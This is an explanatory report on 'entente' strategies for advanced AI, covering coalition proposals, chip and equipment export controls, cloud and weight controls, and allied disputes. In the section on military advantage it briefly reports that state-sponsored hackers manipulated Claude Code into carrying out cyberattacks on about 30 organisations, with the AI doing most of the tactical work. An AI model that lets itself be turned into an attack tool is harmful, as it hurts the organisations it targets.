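# Entente strategies for advanced AI: sharing benefits while keeping control

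## What entente proposals offer and what they ask

An entente strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan in which a coalition of democracies leads in the most advanced AI, denies rival states the means to build it, and shares its economic and scientific benefits with states that support the coalition. The idea took shape in a few essays and papers in 2024. The name became widely known that October through *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei described an "entente strategy" as his current guess at how democracies could keep the upper hand.

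The proposals share a basic trade. The coalition keeps security-critical AI, meaning AI that changes military, intelligence or cyber power. Other states receive medicines, economic growth, access to AI services and sometimes chips. In return they accept a condition, which varies by proposal. A state might have to back the spread of democracy, regulate AI for safety, or join the coalition's trade restrictions on rivals.

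### The inputs, and the positions a state can hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one through a training run, an enormous calculation over a great deal of data. Compute means the chips and data centres that do this calculation and later run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The amount of compute used for training is growing fast. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), Belfield (2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times more computing power to train than GPT-2.

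Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. This matters for any sharing deal because a company can switch off a customer's account but cannot recall copied weights.

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut everyone else off. The AI chip supply chain has several. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that can build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines this requires. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe together contribute more than 90 percent of the chain's total value. Belfield compares this with the trade in nuclear goods, where each item on the international control list has between 6 and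 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have between one and three.

Export controls let a government use a supply chokepoint as leverage. The government forbids its firms to sell certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or requires them to get a licence first. The United States imposed such controls on advanced chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and several allies later joined.

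A state can be a core member of the coalition, a recipient of its benefits or a rival. Core members have frontier AI or control a part of the supply chain that others cannot replace. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all qualify. The policy institute RAND makes the case for Japan in *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China*, pointing to the kind of ally that has advanced AI of its own, controls key inputs and has its own ties to powerful third countries. Recipients lack that leverage, and the coalition offers them benefits in exchange for support. Most of the Global South (the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) would start as recipients, including rich buyers of chips such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The coalition denies AI inputs to rivals, chiefly China. A country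 can also decline the offer and stay outside the coalition without being a rival.

### Safety regulation as the price

O'Keefe published his plan in July 2024. Its name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to spread peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Member states would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Second, the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Third, all members would work to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk AI systems, using export controls on chips, limits on cloud computing and protection of model weights against theft.

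The commitments reinforce each other. Regulation and export controls cost a state money and limit its freedom of action, and the shared benefits compensate for this. The controls also stop outsiders from attracting business with lax rules. An international body would set standards, each member would write them into its own law, and inspectors and fellow members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

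On the benefits themselves O'Keefe is frank that nobody yet knows what an attractive and just scheme would look like. He suggests a menu from which recipients could choose:

- subsidised access to frontier models
- help in adapting models to local needs
- dedicated inference capacity
- building up domestic expertise
- cash

He wants recipient states to take the lead in drafting these terms, partly because some in the Global South feel that comparable nuclear programmes fell short, and partly because China makes competing offers with fewer conditions. He also sees a risk that a state could collect compute and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be useful to recipients but of little help to defectors, which is hard to achieve.

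The penalty under this plan is exclusion, not military action. O'Keefe concedes that the plan works best if private companies do most of the frontier development, because governments will find it harder to restrain their own programmes than to regulate somebody else's. This is a serious weakness because the plan depends on the United States, whose government has perhaps the strongest security reasons to build such systems itself.

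Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a more mechanical trade in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. An International AI Agency would check whether a country regulates frontier AI properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that failed the check. To pass, a country would have to make its AI companies do roughly four things: report planned frontier training runs and assess their risks, guard model weights, disclose large data centres, and submit models to safety tests before release.

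Belfield gives two reasons to think chips could work as both reward and penalty. The agreement would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so it would leave nearly all trade unaffected. These chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a country cannot avoid the effects of a cut-off by stockpiling them, which means a certificate keeps its value after the first delivery.

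The offer is weak for poorer countries. Permission to import chips is worth little to a government that could never afford a frontier data centre. Belfield discusses benefits for the Global South mostly in a footnote, where he says its bargaining power needs further research. He gives more attention to allies, who could join a US-led public-private project to train frontier models. They would get access to the results and a right to be consulted, but the US government would probably make the decisions.

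### Support for democracy as the price

Amodei's October 2024 essay is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and work, and spends only a few paragraphs on the entente. In his proposal, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses the resulting lead, which may be temporary, to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and to distribute AI's benefits to a widening group of countries ("the carrot"). In exchange, those countries support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off if they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. The optimistic outcome is an "eternal 1991" in which democracies remain dominant.

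Amodei thinks that perhaps half of AI-driven health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and his "dream scenario" has the developing world growing at 20 percent a year. He describes these gains in a part of the essay about moral duty, where he says that leaving poor countries out would be a terrible moral failure. But a few pages later, the coalition offers benefits in exchange for support. It can't use a malaria vaccine to win political support unless it is willing to withhold the vaccine, and withholding it would be the failure that Amodei condemns. Presumably he would give some benefits freely and attach conditions to others, but he does not say which.

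Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to help dissidents and to open channels of information that authoritarian governments cannot block. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on his essay, identifies a new combination in this plan, which offers autocracies benefits to stop competing and then uses the same technology to defeat their censorship. A ruling party that took the deal would be accepting a threat to its own survival. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark rejects the strategy outright because he thinks only the machines would win a US–China race to human-level AI.

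Amodei says in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the strategy he describes. The online copy of his essay still called that paper forthcoming in September 2026, and web searches turn up no RAND publication with that title. RAND may have dropped the paper, kept it private or released it under another name. Its later public work on AI strategy does not replace it. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six archetypal strategies to help planners think. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to bring the opposing camps together.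 Tegmark writes that both Amodei and RAND use the name "entente", but a footnote is not enough evidence to cite RAND as a sponsor of the strategy.

### The versions of 2026

By 2026 the main advocate of the entente was Anthropic. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, compares a world in which the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months with one in which the two sides are nearly level. The company asks policymakers to close the gaps through which Chinese laboratories still get American chips and allied chipmaking equipment, and to promote exports of American AI. It also asks them to stop "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory trains its own model on answers collected from somebody else's.

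This version has no formal membership or terms of entry. Other countries are mainly partners and customers. Anthropic expects the lead itself to attract them, because a better product draws in more countries, and the larger market and coalition then strengthen the lead further. The customers' outside option, meaning the best they can do if they refuse, could undermine this. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through lower-cost markets with models that are cheaper and good enough.

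A month later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, returned to the idea of a coalition with members and rules. He gives it six elements:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to deny both to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards.
- They use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic benefits within the coalition, for instance by harmonising the approval of medicines. He adds that coordination could help bring benefits to developing countries.
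- They defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, which includes producing enough drones and cyberdefences and sharing intelligence.
- They reject AI-powered repression, a danger that he had written about in *The Adolescence of Technology* that January, and they adopt safeguards for civil liberties.
- They cooperate on economic support if AI causes mass unemployment, since such crises can spread across borders.

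Like-minded democracies would form the coalition first, and less naturally aligned countries would join later if they were willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the members would at least be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed committed to repression.

This offer is bigger than the one in 2024. Medicines and growth are benefit-sharing because they make a country better off without changing the balance of power much. Chipmaking equipment, shared intelligence and mutual defence do change it, so offering them is power-sharing. But the bigger offer goes to members. Under the 2024 proposal, a country could support the coalition from outside and receive benefits. In June 2026, Amodei mostly describes countries as in or out, and wants the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

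| Proposal | What the coalition withholds | What it offers | Condition of entry | May autocracies join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk model weights | Model access, local adaptation, inference capacity, expertise, cash | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing and aligned export controls | Left open; most willing states could join |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips | Those same chips; for allies, a joint frontier project | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Possibly for chips, with a path even for China; adversaries stay out of the joint project |
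| Amodei, October 2024 | Chips, chipmaking equipment, military superiority | Health and economic benefits | Support for the strategy to promote democracy | Adversaries may take the bargain once they give up competing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Chips, chipmaking equipment, overseas data centres and model access, from China | American AI as an export | None | No membership to join |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips, equipment, mutual defence, economic benefits | Common standards on AI risk and repression, and aligned export controls | Less aligned states may, if they meet the standards |

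### How the condition changed

Between October 2024 and June 2026, Amodei considerably changed what he asked of countries joining an entente. He first asked them to support a strategy for promoting democracy, which concerns how other people are governed. He now asks them to meet standards for what they do with AI, and he promises that each nation will keep full authority over its own affairs. A monarchy could accept these terms more easily. The wider debate did not move from democracy to safety, because O'Keefe and Belfield had already asked for regulation in 2024. Amodei moved towards their position but kept a condition about repression, which neither of them had required for entry.

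The new demand includes much of the old one. The safeguards that Amodei wants members to copy include making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, banning their domestic use, limiting bulk surveillance, and giving citizens a right to AI advice as good as the government's own when the government acts against them. A one-party state could adopt these safeguards on paper but would struggle to apply them without courts that sometimes rule against the party.

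Amodei also does not say who would judge compliance or how countries would be admitted or expelled. O'Keefe and Belfield both propose an international body to check compliance. A Gulf monarchy with money for data centres could not learn from Amodei's essay which reforms would get it in or which government would decide.

Three of these five texts come from Anthropic or its chief executive, and the company stands to gain from some of their recommendations. Chip controls hold back competing Chinese laboratories, action against distillation protects Anthropic's models from copying, and export promotion helps to sell them. Amodei also asks for rules that would bind his own company, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of a dangerous model, so self-interest does not explain all of these recommendations. But Anthropic's claim that the existing chip controls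 are "incredibly successful" needs support from people who do not compete with the firms those controls restrict.

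## How the coalition withholds chips, models and military advantage

Amodei's 2024 essay used "the stick" to mean military superiority, but an entente strategy has a second stick, denying rivals the chips and machines they need to build advanced AI. Denial slows rivals down even if nobody threatens them. Military superiority also requires the coalition's armed forces to use the extra time well, and they could fail to do so even if the export controls worked perfectly.

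### From a lead in AI to a military lead

Hacking provides the clearest evidence that AI changes the balance of power. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, and Anthropic itself attributed the attacks to China. If that attribution is right, the hackers did not need a Chinese frontier model because they could use an American one.

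A short lead can matter a lot in this field. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit those bugs before anyone fixed them.

In a conventional war the advantage is less certain. Chhabra himself notes that China has more than twice America's manufacturing and defence industrial base and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity. He warns that the United States could run out of critical munitions within weeks. Better targeting models are of little help without missiles, so the coalition could keep its lead in AI without gaining military superiority.

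### Chipmaking equipment

The coalition focuses on denying China compute because China has plenty of the other inputs to AI. In 2024 China added more than ten times as much net electricity capacity as the United States, and Chhabra thinks it has no serious shortage of talent either. The coalition can try to withhold compute, and the models trained with it, at five stages.

| Stage | Who controls it | Main rule in December 2026 | Main ways round it |
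|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers | No sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines; licences for some older ones | Stockpiling; making advanced chips on older machines |
| AI chips | American designers; TSMC in Taiwan | US licence for sales to China and to Chinese-owned firms abroad | Smuggling; front companies |
| Cloud access | Data-centre operators worldwide | US licence to supply chips to centres that serve Chinese-owned firms on a large scale | Intermediaries; hidden ownership |
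| Model weights | The developers | No dedicated US export control | Theft; weights that developers publish themselves |
| Model access | The developers | Mostly the companies' own terms of service | Fraudulent accounts; distillation |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes the machines that use it. Since 2019, Dutch controls, imposed partly because of American pressure, have prevented ASML from selling these machines to China. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, one machine bound for a Chinese customer contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, the Americans shared an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

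The controls on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines leave much larger gaps. The Dutch restricted the best of these in 2023, but Chinese companies bought as many of the others as they could. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023.

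SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, uses these machines to make Huawei's AI processors, but the process is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks China's chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with their current tools.

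The United States also claims authority over some machines and chips made abroad using American technology, under a "foreign direct product rule". Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the Commerce Department widened this authority in December 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. China still cannot make this memory at scale, according to Anthropic. A Chinese factory with enough lithography machines would therefore still lack an important component.

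Chhabra calls chipmaking equipment the coalition's most durable leverage. A smuggled chip adds a little to China's supply and then goes out of date, whereas a full set of machines can produce new chips for years. China's stockpile of DUV machines therefore probably weakens export controls more than any shipment of smuggled chips.

### Chips and the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it began requiring licences for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for companies that fabricate and package chips, so that a Chinese designer could not order advanced chips from TSMC under another name.

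Smugglers have found buyers despite export controls. Anthropic cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, trained its latest model on banned chips.

The most ambitious attempt to control chips worldwide was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe how it sorted every country into one of three groups:

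- A small set of close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off.
- A large middle group could buy chips for most commercial purposes but faced limits on large computing clusters.

In the middle group, a company could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s (then a standard AI chip) a year without a licence. A whole country could receive about 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States.

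Data-centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The major cloud providers with trusted status could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. Even these providers could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world.

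The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Developers could send these weights only to organisations headquartered in the closely allied countries, and only under strict cybersecurity standards. Models with published weights were exempt.

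Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy identify three aims behind this design: control over the technology, sales of American products, and leverage over undecided states. The rule was probably the closest any government has come to writing an entente into law. But its list of close allies left out Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe, and it set out no way to move up from the middle group. A country could do everything Washington asked and double its cap without becoming a member. Resentment at these limits spread well beyond the allies.

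The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before the Diffusion Rule's main provisions were due to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule. It replaced the rule with separate deals with individual governments. One deal was to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That annual figure is ten times what the rule's basic cap allowed a country over three years.

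Dropping the rule also caused confusion about the controls on China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision left an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through their operations abroad, and that nobody knows how many they bought. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to close the gap. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS held that the 2023 licence requirement had stayed in force throughout, so officially there had never been a gap. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

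Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in May 2025 that controls on one set of smuggling routes would push the trade elsewhere, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion to China. The US government evidently saw a risk of smuggling through Brazil, though the requirements do not prove that smugglers had moved there.

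### Selling H200s to the rival

While trying to stop smuggling, the US government also started to approve sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best, to selected Chinese customers. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse a licence for such a chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips such as AMD's MI325X.

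The new policy, set out in a Federal Register rule (2026), requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and that the US government charged a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the country. Sales from third countries stayed under the old presumption of denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

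By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had let Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD buy a combined 272,000 AI chips, according to congressional data in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent's share was 150,000, although it had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts the total for all buyers at nearly 880,000. The department approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested.

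Some of the vetting looks weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that *New York Times* reporters visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

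Few of the chips reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing did not want them there. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026), China started to admit some deliveries in August, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping them.

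In 2026, China's import policy probably did more than American export policy to keep H200s out of the country. The coalition cannot rely on this, because Beijing could allow imports whenever its laboratories needed the chips badly enough. Members of Congress want Congress to be able to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would give it that power.

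### Cloud access

A company can train a model on rented chips in somebody else's data centre. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Anthropic, found that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models this way, on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American export law covered selling the chips but did not clearly cover renting them out.

BIS's November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to other embargoed countries, and it adds together the computing power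 of data centres that share workloads.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre needs authorisation from BIS to start providing restricted access with chips it has already installed. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must obtain records showing who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

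One exemption still lets Chinese companies rent computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. This exemption could be hard to police, because an inspector would have to know what the chips were calculating to be sure nobody was using them to train a frontier model.

It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not been enacted. A data-centre company challenging the rule in court could cite the agency's own past statements.

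The government was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Commerce was already facing criticism over its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted to blacklist the company, but Commerce had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

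### Weights and model access

The November 2026 rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule and with it the American export control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists no replacement for that control among the new measures. Washington now has tighter controls than in 2024 on the hardware used to make frontier models, but the protection of the finished models depends mainly on their owners' security. This gap is strange because a thief who copied the weights would get the result of a training run without needing the chips.

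Companies also decide who may use their models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in China, wherever in the world those companies are. In December, Chhabra said he knew of no other frontier developer with such a rule. He asked Congress to consider applying it to the whole industry. This would benefit Anthropic, which otherwise loses customers that its competitors can keep.

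A laboratory can get around such bans by distillation, collecting a model's answers through thousands of accounts opened under false names. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that this is illegal, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. But a law would not make the accounts much easier to spot, and some knowledge leaks in other ways. CNAS mentions the theory that DeepSeek learned how OpenAI's o1 model worked partly from conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

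### How long is the lead?

Estimates put the United States far ahead in hardware. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It cites another estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that factories made perhaps a hundred times as many of the American ones.

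Most of these figures come from people with something to gain. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls. Chhabra took the production figures from testimony by Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who were defending their department's budget. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell more chips, and Huang argued that the controls help its Chinese competitors. The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent or buy with a licence.

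The gap between models is much smaller. Edwards and Emberson found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models take 4 months to match the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Anthropic says only that American models are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones.

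The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is an imperfect measure of China's position. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but Anthropic says they now keep their best work private. If so, China is closer to the frontier than the lag suggests. China could also be further behind, because a model can match its competitor on a published test and still be worse at real work. Even so, a lag of 4 to 7 months is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

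A rough calculation shows why the small lag is surprising. CNAS cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months as developers find better methods. If the leader has *r* times as much compute as its rival, the rival's supply stays constant, and both have access to the same methods, the rival could match one of the leader's models after 8 × log₂(*r*) months. An eightfold advantage would mean a lag of 24 months, and an elevenfold advantage about 28. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 1.4-fold advantage.

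Anthropic says Chinese laboratories make up the difference with smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation. If so, closing these routes could lengthen the lead a great deal. But other explanations are that China's supply of compute is growing, that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers instead of training the next model, and that Chinese researchers may simply be very good. The coalition could close every loophole and still have a lead of well under a year, so 12 to 24 months looks like an optimistic target.

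The coalition's military advantage would then depend on how quickly its armed forces can adopt new models. Anthropic expects whoever controls a new model to be able to use it in the field within weeks. A four-month lead gives the coalition a real but brief advantage if its forces can move that fast. If they need a year to buy and test a system, their rival will have a similar one before they finish.

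### Why denial needs allied consent

The United States cannot run these controls alone, and its allies lose sales because of them. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China provided 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Japan's Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. TSMC has to refuse orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers who lack approval. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix now need a new American licence every year to keep supplying their factories in China with tools.

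Each ally bears the full cost of its lost sales but shares the security benefit with the others, so each has a reason to keep selling while the others abstain. The temptation is strongest where several countries make similar tools, because a company that holds back may lose the order to a competitor. Chhabra complains that weaker allied controls have already shifted business away from American toolmakers. Cooperation is easier on extreme ultraviolet machines because ASML has a monopoly, so no other country can take the order if the Dutch refuse to sell one.

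The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend the controls to most of the DUV lithography machines that China can still buy. It would also cover repairs and software updates for machines in designated Chinese factories. This is meant to counter stockpiling, since lithography machines gradually stop being useful without maintenance.

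Under the Senate version, the US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to the allies' machines directly. The House version allows 240 days and is stricter about what counts as comparable. Its supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, and Congress had not decided as of early December.

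The Dutch government has fought the bill hard. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop it from passing. IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill* reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that no other country would dictate Dutch policy. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that President Macron of France, appearing beside him, spoke in support of European solidarity. Chen writes for China's state-run *Global Times*, which has a clear incentive to play up the dispute, though it took Jetten's remarks from Reuters.

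Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state report based on Politico's coverage, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as backing the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) notes that European lawmakers also complain of a double standard, since Washington wants to stop European machine sales to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. This complaint seems hard to answer, because the US government was collecting a tariff on H200s bound for China in the same year that Congress debated whether to override Dutch export policy.

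ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would push China to develop competing machines faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his argument has some support. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and Western toolmakers fund part of their research with revenue from China. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before the controls existed, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Both could be right, in which case the controls slow China now but make the chokepoint less useful later.

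Some opponents of the MATCH Act still expect the allies to stay aligned, and think private pressure and bargaining work better than a deadline. *Amuse on X* cites the cancelled sale of the extreme ultraviolet machine and the fact that the Dutch took over Washington's licensing of two DUV models in September 2024. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, gave this view some support when he said Europe was ready to coordinate more closely with the United States "on an equal footing".

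Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule against ASML, whose machines depend on American components and software. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think using it broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky. They warn that if Washington cut off its close allies from American chips, the allies might, in the worst case, lift the restrictions they already have. A similar reaction to the MATCH Act would harm the coalition far more than stopping more DUV sales could help it.

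The precedents for Dutch cooperation are reassuring on the most advanced chipmaking machines, but the Dutch gave up that trade when it had barely begun. DUV sales and servicing are an established business worth billions, and the Dutch are being asked to give it up over a threat that matters less to them. The Center for European Policy Analysis notes that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that many Europeans suspect Washington is too accommodating towards Moscow. Whether the Dutch agree to further controls will probably depend on what the United States offers in return, including on matters unrelated to chips.

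## What the coalition can share, and how much control each form gives away

Besides letting its partners buy chips, the United States could pay for medicines, subsidise the use of American models, hand over the models themselves, or let partners vote on what its laboratories build next. Some of these offers would barely strengthen the recipient, while others could make it a serious power in AI. They also differ in how much the coalition could take back after a quarrel.

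### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing comes from Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2024. It depends on whether a gift changes the balance of power. Aid money and monitored access to an American model count as benefits, while model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over major decisions about frontier AI count as power.

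Justen admits that the line between benefits and power is fuzzy. Money is normally a benefit, but a very large sum that the giver cannot take back starts to look like power, presumably because the recipient could spend it on an AI programme of its own.

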